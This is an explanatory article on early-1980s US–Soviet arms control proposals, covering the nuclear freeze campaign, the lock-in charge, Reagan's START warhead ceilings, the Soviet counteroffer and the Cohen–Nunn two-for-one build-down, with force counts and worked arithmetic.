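# Nuclear build-down and deep-cut proposals as alternatives to a freeze

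## The freeze, the lock-in charge and the rival proposals

Between 1981 and 1983, US senators and officials proposed deep cuts and build-downs to shrink the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, as alternatives to a nuclear freeze. A freeze is a mutual halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons at existing levels. Critics made the "lock-in charge" that such a halt would make one side's present disadvantage permanent. Deep cuts would bring both sides down to equal, much lower ceilings before a freeze or in place of one. A build-down would let a side deploy new weapons only if it retired a larger number of old ones. Both approaches allowed modernization, the replacement of ageing weapons with new types, which a freeze would forbid.

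### What the freeze asked for

Randall Forsberg, a former editor at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, wrote "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race," the April 1980 text from which the American freeze campaign grew. Several peace groups were then promoting a halt by the United States alone. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them most Americans would agree with them if they made the halt bilateral. Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* quotes her as saying the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people."

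The Call asked both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, as well as missiles and new aircraft whose main purpose was to deliver them. Forsberg published a fuller version in November 1982, which the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* summarizes. Under Forsberg's version, both sides would also stop making uranium-235 and plutonium for weapons. They could repair existing weapons or replace worn-out ones with others of the same type. New submarines could replace old ones, one for one, provided they carried existing missiles.

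The proposal reached Congress on 10 March 1982, when Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a joint resolution. It called on the two governments first to "decide when and how to achieve a mutual and verifiable freeze" and then to pursue major reductions "through annual percentages or equally effective means". Kennedy and Hatfield therefore wanted cuts as well, but they disagreed with their opponents about the order of the steps and about whether the first agreement would oblige anyone to take the second step. In an AP/NBC poll that April, 74 percent of respondents supported a verifiable bilateral freeze.

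### Warheads, launchers and throw-weight

A warhead is the nuclear explosive that a missile carries to its target. A launcher is the silo or submarine tube that fires the missile. Strategic forces, those able to reach the other superpower's homeland, were of three kinds: intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos, submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs), and heavy bombers. The bombers carried bombs, short-range missiles and, on the American side by 1982, air-launched cruise missiles (ALCMs), which are small pilotless aircraft with nuclear warheads.

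A MIRVed missile carries several warheads, each aimed at its own target. The American Minuteman III had three and some versions of the Soviet SS-18 had ten, so the number of missiles no longer determined the number of warheads. If an attacker assigns two warheads to each enemy silo, one ten-warhead missile threatens five silos.

Throw-weight is the weight of warheads and associated equipment that a missile can deliver, and it measures potential destructive power. In September 1983, Reagan's national security adviser, William Clark, sent him an interagency paper that explained the concern that, if both sides have equal numbers of warheads, the side with more throw-weight can build larger ones, or quickly add more if it abandons the treaty (*Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Clark)*).

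SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1979 but the US Senate never ratified, was the existing framework for counting these weapons. It set equal ceilings on both sides' missile launchers and bombers, with lower limits for particular types within those totals. Reagan opposed the treaty but promised in May 1982 not to undercut it, and the later proposals kept its counting rules.

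### The lock-in charge

The Soviet Union made the lock-in charge before the United States did in 1982. In 1964 the United States formally proposed freezing the number and characteristics of strategic delivery vehicles, and the Soviet Union refused, saying a freeze would keep it in a position of strategic inferiority.

Three weeks after the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution, President Reagan (1982) told reporters that the Soviet Union had "a definite margin of superiority" and that a freeze would be dangerous to the United States. In a radio address on 17 April, Reagan (1982) conceded that a freeze "would be fine if we were equal in strategic capability." He made his fullest case a year later in Los Angeles, arguing in *Remarks by President Reagan* that a freeze would reward Moscow for fifteen years of military expansion while "locking us into our existing equipment".

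Critics of the freeze based much of their argument on timing. They pointed out that in the preceding ten years the Soviet Union had deployed three new types of ICBM (the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19), while the United States had deployed none. The American replacements (the ten-warhead MX missile, the Trident II submarine missile, and the B-1 and Stealth bombers) had not yet been deployed. A freeze in 1982 or 1983 would have come after the Soviet modernization and before the American one.

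Four complaints run together in the charge. They need separate treatment, because a rule can satisfy one of them and leave another untouched.

The complaint about unequal numbers rested mainly on missiles and their size. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) listed 1,398 Soviet ICBM launchers against 1,052 for the United States, 989 submarine launchers against 520, and 12 million pounds of throw-weight against 3.3 million. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported a somewhat narrower throw-weight gap, about 11 million pounds against 4 million. Heritage calculated an overall Soviet lead of 1.63 to 1 in launchers, but it counted 835 Soviet bombers, including medium-range aircraft. With the 345 bombers that the press reported in 1983, the lead shrinks to about 1.4 to 1. Heritage also conceded an American lead in total warheads, roughly 9,000 to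 7,500.

Reagan said in Los Angeles that three-quarters of Soviet strategic warheads were on delivery systems five years old or less, while three-quarters of American ones were on systems at least fifteen years old. Two Princeton researchers, Feiveson and von Hippel, had already disputed this general picture. Their January 1983 article, *The freeze and the counterforce race*, pointed out that all Minuteman III and Poseidon missiles had entered service since 1970 and all Trident I missiles since 1980. By their figures, these three types carried about two-thirds of all American warheads, which is hard to reconcile with Reagan's fraction. The most likely explanation is that he treated a submarine's missiles as being as old as the submarine. Forsberg's freeze allowed new submarines, so the complaint about ageing is strongest for bombers. Feiveson and von Hippel granted that bombers would have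 a real problem with age if a freeze lasted for decades, but they expected reductions to replace the freeze long before then.

The vulnerability of land-based missiles troubled even some critics who rejected Reagan's claim of Soviet superiority. By Feiveson and von Hippel's account, the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, about 4,000 warheads accurate and powerful enough to destroy a silo, roughly four for each American silo. The United States had 2,100 Minuteman warheads for 1,400 Soviet silos. A freeze would keep those Soviet warheads in place and forbid a new, less vulnerable American missile. As first proposed, it would also let the Soviet Union improve its air defences and anti-submarine capabilities, so critics expected American bombers and submarines to become vulnerable in time.

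The two researchers also calculated how much the exposed silos mattered. They assumed a Soviet first strike in a crisis, with two warheads aimed at each silo and a fifth of the silos surviving. The Soviet Union would use some 2,100 warheads to destroy about 1,700 American ones. The United States would keep about 2,000 equivalent megatons, a measure of explosive power that adjusts for the area each blast covers. The Defense Department had estimated in 1969 that 200 would destroy 72 percent of Soviet industry. The calculation is a good answer to the fear of a disarming strike, but a weaker one to Reagan's worry that the Soviet Union could absorb American retaliation "and hit us again", since some 3,000 Soviet ICBM warheads would remain after the attack on the silos. Soviet silos were exposed too. About two-thirds of Soviet warheads were on ICBMs, compared with only a quarter of American ones,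 and the new American missiles that a freeze would stop were largely designed to threaten Soviet silos.

Reagan's most consistent complaint was that a freeze would cost the United States bargaining leverage. A freeze at current levels "would remove any incentive for the Soviets to negotiate seriously in Geneva", he told an evangelical convention in March 1983, in a speech that the State Department's *Editorial Note* reprints. The Heritage Foundation cited two precedents. It argued that Moscow accepted the 1972 limits on anti-missile defences to head off a more advanced American system, and that it agreed in 1980 to talk about missiles in Europe only after NATO had committed to deploying its own. Critics added that the freeze resolutions left reductions to a later negotiation, which the Soviet Union could stall if it was content with the frozen levels. Feiveson and von Hippel answered that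 the administration had not offered to give up any of its planned silo-killing weapons in the talks. This is a strong reply, because a planned weapon is useful in a bargain only if its owner will trade it, though the two precedents suggest that such trades did sometimes happen.

### The parity reply

The freeze campaign answered the lock-in charge by denying that the Soviet Union was ahead. In May 1982 the Texas Observer reported the reply of the campaign's national executive committee to Reagan, which was that "overall parity" gave both sides a chance to stop without either gaining a significant advantage. Forsberg said that both forces were partly vulnerable but that neither country could disarm the other by striking first, and she called this "a stable balance". The campaign's allies could also cite the Defense Department's annual report for fiscal 1982, which described the two countries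 as "roughly equal in strategic nuclear power", although the outgoing Carter administration had prepared it.

The counts in circulation in 1983 explain how both camps could cite numbers in good faith. The throw-weight figures date from December 1982.

| Measure | United States | Soviet Union | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles, land and sea | 1,572 | 2,348 | The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour |
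| Missile warheads, press count | 7,100 | 7,500 | The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour |
| Missile warheads deployed, government count | 7,300 | 7,900 | Clark |
| Missile warheads accountable under SALT rules | 8,800 | 8,800 | Clark |
| Bombers | 410 | 345 | The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour |
| Missile throw-weight, million pounds | about 4 | about 11 | Congressional Research Service |

The largest discrepancy, between deployed and accountable warheads, comes from the SALT counting rules. Under these rules, every missile of a type was counted as carrying the highest number of warheads its owner had ever tested on it, and the resulting total is the number of accountable warheads. The American Poseidon missile counted as fourteen warheads but carried about nine in service, by Feiveson and von Hippel's estimate. Their figures imply 304 Poseidons, and five extra warheads on each comes to 1,520, almost exactly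 the 1,500 that separate the two American totals. Officials preferred the higher count because it made verification possible, and it also gave the two sides an equal starting point.

The gap between the press and government counts is smaller and probably reflects different guesses about average warhead loads. Satellites could find silos and submarines but could not show how many warheads a given missile carried.

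Whether to count bomber weapons was a bigger choice. The Soviet Union had a small lead in missile warheads, but when Feiveson and von Hippel included bombs and cruise missiles for 1982, they counted 9,378 American warheads and 8,029 Soviet ones. The two sides were therefore roughly equal in total warheads, though not in missile numbers or throw-weight. The complaint about unequal numbers depends on which of these measures one thinks a treaty should equalize.

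### The rival proposals by date

In mid-1983 the Heritage Foundation's *The Limits of Arm Control* listed the freeze, ratification of SALT II, a build-down and the gradual elimination of MIRVed land-based missiles among the ideas then competing in Washington.

- 18 November 1981: Reagan names the coming negotiations the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) and calls for "truly substantial reductions", in the speech that Past Daily's *President Reagan and the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks* reproduces.
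- 10 March 1982: Kennedy and Hatfield introduce their resolution for a freeze followed by reductions.
- 30 March 1982: Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner propose the reverse order, with a freeze only after cuts to equal and much lower levels; Reagan praises their resolution the next day.
- May 1982: Brezhnev calls for a freeze to begin as soon as strategic talks open.
- June 1982: START opens in Geneva, where the United States proposes equal ceilings of 5,000 missile warheads and 850 missiles.
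- 5 August 1982: The House of Representatives rejects a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 and adopts a reduce-first substitute.
- January 1983: Senator William Cohen proposes the build-down, under which each new warhead would cost two old ones.
- April 1983: A presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft recommends a small ICBM with a single warhead.
- 4 May 1983: The House passes a heavily amended freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149.
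- September 1983: Supporters of the build-down advance the double build-down, with parallel declines in missile warheads and in total destructive capacity.
- 4 October 1983: Reagan adds a build-down to the American position in START, and on the same day the Soviet Union submits a freeze resolution to the United Nations.
- 31 October 1983: The Senate sets aside Kennedy's freeze amendment by 58 votes to 40, and the build-down's sponsors withdraw their own amendment without a direct vote on it.

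## Setting equal lower ceilings: the Reagan START proposal

The simplest way to require reductions is to set a ceiling lower than either arsenal and oblige both sides to get under it by an agreed date. Such a rule needs no exchange rate between old and new weapons, and each government chooses what to scrap and what to build. Reagan (1982) proposed a rule of this kind in a speech at Eureka College on 9 May 1982.

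### The ceilings

In the speech, Reagan proposed reducing missile warheads on both sides to equal ceilings "at least a third below the current levels", with no more than half of the remaining warheads on land. A second phase would bring further limits, including an equal ceiling on missile throw-weight below the current American level. The speech gave no totals, but five days later Reagan signed a secret directive, the White House's *U.S. Approach to START Negotiations* (1982), which limited each side to 850 deployed missiles and 5,000 missile warheads, of which at most 2,500 could be on ICBMs.

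The proposal would set an equal limit on bombers at roughly current levels and leave cruise missiles and deeper bomber cuts to the second phase. Harry Wrenn, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, explained the official reasoning that December in a brief for Congress, *Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START)* (Wrenn 1982). He wrote that missiles can strike quickly, while bombers take several hours to reach their targets and are essentially weapons of retaliation. That is a respectable reason for dealing with missiles first, but this order also suited the United States, which had the advantage in bombers and cruise missiles.

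The directive included one goal that officials were to keep from the public, which was to cut Soviet throw-weight in the first phase to less than half its current total, below 2.5 million kilograms (about 5.5 million pounds). American negotiators were to get this cut indirectly, through limits on the missiles themselves. In Geneva they proposed that neither side keep more than 210 medium and heavy ICBMs, of which no more than 110 could be heavy. The Soviet SS-18 was the only heavy missile in either force that this would seriously affect. In October the chief American negotiator, Edward Rowny, told his Soviet counterpart, V. P. Karpov, that these sub-limits were meant to reduce the disparity in throw-weight. His cable is in the Reagan Library's *START (Strategic Arms Reduction Talks)*, a folder of White House papers.

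### Warheads instead of launchers

The SALT negotiators had counted launchers, which are hard to hide, but a silo counted once whether its missile carried one warhead or ten. An administration fact sheet in the Reagan Library folder estimated that the Soviet ICBM force alone could have grown to more than 8,000 warheads within the SALT II limits. Rowny gave the same reason for changing the unit in an oral history, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny*, where he recalled that Reagan made warheads "the main object of reductions."

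Using warheads as the unit of limitation was itself a compromise. By Wrenn's account, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Department seem to have wanted to use throw-weight, while Alexander Haig, then secretary of state, reportedly argued for something closer to past practice that Soviet negotiators might accept. Haig won, and the proposal left the harder question of throw-weight to its second phase.

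The new unit made cheating harder to detect. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that the two governments would need an agreed way to determine how many warheads a missile carried. A limit on missiles also required knowing where spares were stored, which mattered less under a launcher limit because a spare had no silo to fire it from. In a further directive that September, the White House warned that the Soviet Union could use stored ICBMs for a "large-scale breakout" if a treaty expired or collapsed, and added restrictions on them to the American position.

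Lower totals make this problem worse. A hundred hidden missiles with ten warheads each would have added about 14 percent to the Soviet missile warheads of 1982, but 20 percent to a force of 5,000. The administration answered that the danger was a reason to demand strong verification, not to reject reductions. It said it would insist on some form of on-site inspection, although it had announced the ceilings before working out how to verify them.

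### Equal ceilings and unequal cuts

Wrenn set out the administration's own figures for the eliminations that each side would have to make. The percentages below follow from them.

| Measure | Ceiling | US total | US cut | Soviet total | Soviet cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile warheads | 5,000 | 7,452 | 2,452 (33%) | 7,400 | 2,400 (32%) |
| ICBM warheads | 2,500 | 2,152 | none | 5,500 | 3,000 (55%) |
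| Missiles | 850 | 1,596 | 746 (47%) | 2,348 | 1,498 (64%) |
| Throw-weight, million pounds (second phase) | about 4 | about 4 | none | about 11 | about 7 (64%) |

The 5,000-warhead ceiling alone would have required almost the same cut from both sides. Every other limit fell more heavily on the Soviet Union because it had more of what was being limited. The United States could have met the warhead ceiling by cutting only submarine warheads. The Soviet Union would have had to scrap 3,000 ICBM warheads, 600 more than the overall ceiling required, and could then have added 600 at sea to return to the ceiling. In effect, the ICBM limit would have pushed the Soviet Union toward submarines, on which it relied less than the United States did.

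*President Reagan's START Proposal* (Tinajero 1982), by a second analyst at the Congressional Research Service, identifies which missiles would be cut. It assumes that cuts would begin in 1984 and bring both sides to the ceilings by the end of 1988, and that the United States would deploy 100 MX missiles and then the Trident II, each with ten warheads.

| Force | End of 1983 | After the cuts and the new American deployments |
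|---|---|---|
| US ICBMs | 52 Titan II, 450 Minuteman II, 550 Minuteman III | 370 Minuteman III, 100 MX |
| US submarine missiles | 304 Poseidon, 264 Trident I | 288 Trident II |
| Soviet ICBMs | 518 SS-11, 60 SS-13, 152 SS-17, 360 SS-19, 308 SS-18 | 300 SS-19, 70 SS-18 |
| Soviet submarine missiles | 950 of several types | 472 of several types |

Reagan would later complain that three-quarters of American warheads were on old delivery systems. This projected American force is one plausible mix among many, but it shows that his own proposal would have let him reverse that proportion while cutting the total by a third. Of its 4,990 warheads, 3,880, or more than three-quarters, are on missiles not yet deployed in 1982.

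The Soviet list loses 1,028 ICBMs, of which 578 are old single-warhead types and 450 are the newer SS-17s, SS-18s and SS-19s. The American list loses mainly Titans, Minuteman IIs and Poseidons. Critics whom Wrenn summarized said that the United States would have had to retire its older systems within several years anyway, and that Moscow was being asked to "trade the present for the future".

The sub-limits that Rowny took to Geneva would have allowed the Soviet Union 210 medium and heavy ICBMs, compared with 370 in Tinajero's projection. Karpov objected that his country could not then use its full allowance of 2,500 ICBM warheads without rebuilding its forces. According to Rowny's cable, Karpov calculated that if the Soviet Union put half of its 850 missiles on land, it could have 110 heavy missiles with ten warheads each, 100 medium ones with six, and 215 others with one, for a total of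 1,915 warheads. Rowny asked whether he was proposing to lower the limit to 1,915, and Karpov said he was only illustrating the inequality.

Karpov's case was stronger than his example made it look. Even if the Soviet Union gave up submarine missiles and put all 850 missiles on land, it would have only 2,340 warheads by the same calculation. And 1,915 is fewer than the 2,152 ICBM warheads the United States already had. An equal ceiling can therefore be out of reach for one side when sub-limits restrict the types of missile that would fill it.

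The plan thus went further than the complaint about unequal numbers required. It would have equalized warheads and missiles at once and throw-weight later, the measures on which Reagan believed the Soviet Union was ahead or dangerous. The United States would have kept its lead in bomber weapons through the first phase.

### Fewer and more valuable targets

The ceilings did much less to reduce the vulnerability of land-based missiles. Wrenn reported that under the ceilings the ratio of Soviet warheads to American silos would not fall from about four to one, and could rise to six or even twelve to one, depending on the missiles each side chose. The cause was the 850-missile limit, which cut missiles more steeply than warheads. A side that reached both ceilings would average 5.9 warheads per missile, compared with 4.7 for the United States and 3.2 for the Soviet Union in 1982.

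Under Tinajero's projected forces, if both sides dismantled their empty silos, the Soviet Union could aim two warheads at each of the 470 American ICBMs and use only 940 of its 2,500. If a fifth of the silos survived, as Feiveson and von Hippel assumed in their calculation for the existing forces, the attack would destroy about 1,690 American warheads. Without the treaty, the Soviet Union would have needed some 2,100 warheads to destroy about the same number. The treaty would leave it with fewer ICBM warheads after the attack, roughly 1,560 instead of 3,000, so the plan did reduce the second blow that Reagan feared. But each attacking warhead would destroy more than twice as many American warheads, largely because the MX would put 1,000 of them in 100 silos.

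Tinajero saw one way round this. Because the proposal limited missiles but not launchers, each side might keep its empty silos and hide its missiles among them. The Soviet Union would then need 2,000 warheads, nearly its whole ICBM force, to target 1,000 American silos. The United States would need 2,796 to target the Soviet silos, more than it would have. However, inspectors would have to count the missiles without learning which silos held them. In October the administration ruled out this option by instructing its delegation to demand that both sides dismantle or destroy the launchers of retired missiles.

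Officials admitted that the ceilings would not solve the problem of vulnerable American silos. They hoped to solve it by basing the MX differently. In November 1982 Reagan chose Dense Pack, which would place 100 silos so close together that the first Soviet warheads to explode would disable those arriving behind them. Tinajero had already noted that closely spaced silos would work about equally well, or badly, with or without START. If it found no solution, the administration said, it would settle for the "next best thing", equal vulnerability on both sides, even though its policy had begun with concern about American silos.

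Henry Kissinger, secretary of state under Nixon and Ford, extended the objection to submarines in *A New Approach to Arms Control*, a 1983 essay in Time. He calculated that the ceilings would reduce the American missile submarine fleet from the 42 boats permitted under SALT to 15 or fewer. At most ten could be at sea at one time, compared with the 25 to 30 that the United States then kept there. If anti-submarine technology improved, as he thought probable, the treaty would increase vulnerability on land and at sea, although it was meant to reduce it. He traced the instability to "the disproportion between warheads and launchers" and concluded that the remedy was to eliminate multiple warheads. The Scowcroft Commission soon took up a milder form of this idea.

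His starting figure makes the argument look a little stronger than it is, because 42 was the number of boats permitted, and the active fleet in 1982 had 32 by Tinajero's count. He is still right about the direction of the change. In the projection above, 288 Trident II missiles fit on twelve submarines, of which six to eight would normally be at sea. If eight were at sea, losing one would remove 12.5 percent of the warheads at sea.

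The size of the fleet depended on American choices as well as on the ceilings. Tinajero's alternative would put six warheads on each Trident II instead of ten and keep only 30 Minuteman IIIs beside the 100 MXs. The United States could then have 27 submarines under the same limits, with 14 to 18 at sea, and losing one of 18 would remove about 5.5 percent of the force at sea. This fleet would be much more expensive, and he doubted that the shipyards could deliver so many boats by the end of 1992. He also observed that a small fleet would hide in the same area of ocean as a large one, so any given submarine would be about as hard to find, but the Soviet navy could concentrate more of its forces on each one it found. Kissinger's objection is therefore strongest against a cheaper American force that concentrates its warheads on few submarines, which budget constraints also favoured.

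### Reduction first, freeze afterwards

Reagan's proposal had an earlier counterpart in Congress. At the end of March 1982, Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner introduced a resolution that called for a "freeze" at "equal and sharply reduced levels". According to Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*, the White House helped to draft it, and it attracted 61 sponsors in the Senate. That August, the House adopted a substitute by two votes that used nearly the same phrase, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress* (1982).

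Kennedy and Hatfield wanted a freeze first and reductions afterward, while Jackson and Warner wanted the two governments to negotiate a lower level, reduce their arsenals to it, and then freeze. The two sequences end in much the same place if every step succeeds. If the talks stall, however, a freeze already in place keeps both arsenals as they are and bars new types, while under the Jackson-Warner sequence both sides remain free to build.

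Jackson's main example was Europe, where NATO planned to deploy Pershing II and cruise missiles from late 1983 to offset Soviet missiles already in place. "If you freeze first, Western Europe is left naked," he argued. The Congressional Research Service (1982) thought the basic difference between the resolutions was how their sponsors perceived the strategic balance, which explains most of the dispute over whether to freeze or reduce first.

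On 2 July 1982, days after START opened, the Soviet delegation proposed a joint statement that would freeze launchers, bombers and long-range cruise missiles for as long as the negotiations lasted, and restrict the modernization of existing types. Washington preferred to negotiate without a freeze. Its reply, reported in the same cable as the offer in the Reagan Library folder, repeated the lock-in charge.

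Reagan's approach therefore preserved American leverage, which answered the last complaint in the lock-in charge. According to Wrenn, the administration expected Moscow to bargain seriously to prevent an American build-up that the strained Soviet economy could hardly afford to match. But as Feiveson and von Hippel pointed out, the administration had not offered to give up any of its planned types of silo-killing weapons. An agreement would only have reduced their numbers, so the Soviets had some incentive to sign, but less than the administration's account implies.

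The plan's ceiling of 5,000 warheads would bind neither government until both had signed and ratified a treaty, and until then any Soviet lead would continue. The only restraint in the interval was SALT II, which both sides were observing informally. Strobe Talbott, in *Time to START, Says Reagan*, warned that if START failed, the United States might end up with neither Reagan's reductions nor "SALT'S more modest achievements." He reported that the Joint Chiefs shared this worry because the Soviet Union could add ICBMs much faster than the United States could respond.

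### Was the proposal meant to be refused?

Critics suspected that the proposal was meant to fail. The joke in Washington before the Eureka speech was that the talks should be called STALL, and Time judged the proposal "so ambitious—and so favorable to the U.S.—" that people would question its sincerity. Wrenn summarized the accusation that START was a ruse to quiet the freeze movement and sidetrack arms control while the United States rearmed. The critics cited the proposal's lopsided cuts, its lack of verification provisions and the disputed claim of Soviet superiority on which it was based. They added that the Soviet Union had legitimate reasons for building a land-based force, and that a fair negotiator would seek comparable sacrifices as well as equal results.

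The administration answered that it had singled out the most destabilizing weapons, regardless of who owned them, and that it would discuss other systems if Moscow would. It also said that Soviet diplomats could defend Soviet interests themselves, so American diplomats should start from American interests. A one-sided opening bid is normal in bargaining and proves little about the bidder's intentions.

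The secret directive supports the critics' view that the plan was more one-sided than its public version, since officials meant to halve Soviet throw-weight in a phase that supposedly left throw-weight for later. But a government that wanted only a refusal would have had little reason to set itself a confidential goal, or to choose Haig's unit because the Soviet side might find it easier to accept. Although the difference may not have mattered much to the Soviet negotiators, the administration more likely wanted these reductions than a refusal, and was content to wait, and to build weapons, if it could not get them.

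### The Soviet offer of 1,800

Within ten days of Reagan's Eureka speech, Brezhnev welcomed the return to negotiation but called the American terms "absolutely unilateral." Before the talks recessed in mid-August 1982, his delegation surprised Washington by proposing a common ceiling of 1,800 long-range missiles and bombers, 20 percent below the SALT II limits. Wrenn estimated that this would cut Soviet missiles and bombers by about 26 percent and American ones by about 7 percent. So the Soviet Union also accepted that equal ceilings could require unequal cuts, and it offered to make the larger cut in launchers.

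The Soviet conditions were less generous. American instructions for the autumn round, in the Reagan Library folder, list them as a ban on cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres, a limit of four to six submarines of the newest American and Soviet classes, and a link between the reductions and American aircraft based in Europe and on carriers. The first two would have stopped programmes the United States was just beginning. The American delegation was to reply that a ceiling of 1,800 was too high, that launchers were the wrong unit, and that the aircraft did not belong in the talks. Kissinger thought the Soviet plan had the same defect as the American one, because both would cut launchers but leave many warheads on each.

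In the summer of 1983 the Soviet delegation softened its demands on cruise missiles and submarines and added sub-limits for MIRVed missiles. The interagency paper Clark sent to Reagan that September estimated that a Soviet force built up to these limits could have over 11,000 missile warheads, including 6,800 on MIRVed ICBMs. It put the total number of Soviet missile warheads then deployed at 7,900, so a treaty that removed a quarter of Soviet launchers could have allowed missile warheads to increase by nearly 40 percent.

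The estimate is a maximum and does not predict what Moscow would have built. The 1982 Soviet package also included a limit on all "nuclear charges", including bombs and cruise missiles, which might have kept the total lower. American proposals also left room for large numbers of weapons. According to the paper, the position that Reagan revised in June 1983 would in theory have allowed 8,000 air-launched cruise missiles, well over twice the number the United States planned. Each government proposed tight limits on the other's strongest weapons and loose limits on its own. The 1991 treaty limited both launchers and warheads. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives its ceilings as 1,600 missiles and bombers and 4,900 missile warheads.

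## Tying cuts to new weapons: the Cohen–Nunn two-for-one rule

Reagan's equal ceilings required both governments to agree on a final size for their arsenals before either retired anything. In January 1983 William Cohen, a Republican senator from Maine, proposed a rule that postponed the argument about final size. Either side could go on building, but it would have to retire two old warheads for each new one it deployed, a replacement ratio of two for one. A government that built no new weapons would not have to retire any old ones.

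### From "weapons" to warheads

Cohen set out the idea in a Washington Post article on 3 January, "A Guaranteed Arms Build-Down". Both countries would accept the levels in the SALT II treaty, and each would then eliminate "two older, less stabilizing weapons" for every new one. The article did not make clear what counted as a weapon. Ronald Lehman, the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear forces and arms control policy, called the plan ambiguous on this point in a secret memorandum to the White House, *Senator Cohen's Arms Control Proposal*. He noted that SALT II had no overall limit on warheads and bombs, so Cohen's "weapons" could mean missiles and bombers.

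If the rule counted missiles, it could have increased the number of warheads. A side that retired two single-warhead missiles and deployed one ten-warhead missile would have one fewer missile but eight more warheads. Lehman expected the Soviet Union to do something similar at sea by retiring old single-warhead submarine missiles in exchange for the missiles on its new Typhoon submarines. A Typhoon carried 20 missiles with about 160 warheads in total, and Moscow would have had to retire 40 old warheads to deploy them. If the rule counted warheads, Moscow would have had to retire about 320.

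The rule's supporters had settled on counting warheads by early March. The Federation of American Scientists' *Going Beyond a Minimal Freeze* (1983) records a discussion of the rule at a 7 March hearing on the freeze. Alton Frye, who directed the Washington office of the Council on Foreign Relations, attributed the plan to Cohen and Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator from Georgia. Under it, neither country would introduce a new warhead without eliminating two from its inventory. Frye presented this as a quick first step in case a comprehensive agreement took too long to negotiate.

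Cohen, Nunn and Charles Percy, a Republican from Illinois, put the rule to Reagan in a letter of 29 April, which the State Department quotes at length. For each new warhead it deployed, a country would remove two from its "operational inventory". The switch to counting warheads was the most important revision since January. Cohen had started from the SALT II levels, but in the letter they said that the agreement would "ultimately be linked to warhead ceilings" still to be negotiated. They also dropped the words "less stabilizing" from the rule, so a side could retire any two warheads, including those on its safest submarines. The senators expressed their preference for safer weapons separately, by asking for immediate work on a small single-warhead ICBM.

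Two definitions remained unsettled. The letter referred to removing warheads from the "operational inventory" but did not specify what would happen to them afterwards. At the March hearing, William Arkin of the Institute for Policy Studies had warned that a government could reuse the nuclear components of its old warheads in new weapons. The meaning of "newly deployed" was also unclear. The paper that Lehman attached to his memorandum treated nearly all the improvements then under way in the Soviet ICBM force as modifications of existing missiles. If modifications did not count as new, the Soviet Union could have continued them without retiring anything.

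### How the two-for-one rule changes the totals

Suppose that a side has W warheads and deploys n new ones at a replacement ratio of r. It adds n and retires rn, so its new total is

W + n − rn = W − (r − 1)n.

Under a two-for-one rule, a country retires two old warheads for each new one it deploys, so its force shrinks by one warhead each time. A one-for-one rule would be ordinary replacement, with no reduction in the force. A higher ratio requires the country to retire more old weapons for each new one.

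Now suppose that two sides, A and B, start with equal forces and deploy different numbers of new warheads, a and b. The difference between their totals afterwards is

(r − 1)(b − a),

in favour of A if B deploys more. The size of the original forces drops out. Only the difference in deployments matters, multiplied by the ratio minus one, and the side that modernizes more always ends up smaller.

A side also cannot retire more old warheads than it has, so n can be no larger than W/r. A side that replaces its whole force at two for one ends with half as many warheads.

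Suppose two sides have 8,000 warheads each. One has recently modernized and plans only 500 new warheads, while the other has older weapons and plans 3,000.

| | Recently modernized side | Side with older weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads at the start | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| New warheads deployed | 500 | 3,000 |
| Old warheads retired | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Total under two for one | 7,500 | 5,000 |
| Share of the total that is new | 7% | 60% |
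| Total under a freeze | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| New warheads under a freeze | none | none |

The freeze keeps the totals equal but leaves the second side with old weapons. Under the build-down, the second side gets its new weapons, but the other side ends up with 50 percent more warheads. If the second side insists on equal totals, it can deploy only 500 new warheads, and 93 percent of its force will still be old. Each new warhead beyond 500 puts it one more warhead behind.

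A higher ratio would make the choice harder. The Christian Science Monitor's *Senators seek attrition in old nuclear warheads* (1983) reported that the senators' successor plan, offered in September 1983, could require a side to retire as many as three old warheads for each new one. At three for one, the side with older weapons could not complete its programme, because it would run out of old warheads after deploying 2,666 new ones.

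Whether 5,000 mostly new warheads are worth more than 8,000 old ones depends on what the new ones add. If the purpose is to retaliate after a first strike, the relevant measure is how many warheads survive it. Suppose a share s of the old warheads and a share t of the new ones would survive. Trading r old warheads for one new one increases the number of survivors only if t is greater than rs. At two for one, a new warhead must be more than twice as likely to survive as each warhead it replaces.

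Some of the trades open to the United States would have passed this test. Feiveson and von Hippel assumed that a fifth of American silos would survive a Soviet attack, while roughly half to two-thirds of the missile submarines were normally at sea and hard to find. On average, then, 0.4 of every two silo warheads would survive, compared with 0.5 to 0.67 of every submarine warhead. Trading two silo warheads for one submarine warhead would therefore have increased the force that could retaliate. But replacing old submarine missiles with new ones, or old silo missiles with new ones in similar silos, would have roughly halved the survivors from the weapons exchanged. The Pentagon's analysis assumed only these like-for-like exchanges.

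### The Pentagon's count

Lehman told Robert McFarlane, Reagan's deputy national security adviser, that the two-for-one rule would work against the United States however one interpreted it. His main reason was that the United States had more old weapons to replace. The attached paper, which the Pentagon's international security office wrote and called "rough, but revealing", applied the rule to the American programmes.

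| New American weapons | Number | Old weapons retired | Old weapons available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-launched cruise missiles by 1984 | 1,080 | 2,160 | 2,212 bombs and short-range missiles |
| Warheads on six Trident submarines by 1985 | 1,152 | 2,304 | about 5,300 submarine warheads |
| Warheads on 100 MX missiles | 1,000 | 2,000 | about 2,100 Minuteman warheads |
| Missiles and bombers, if the rule counted those | 830 | 1,660 | 1,929 to 2,273 |

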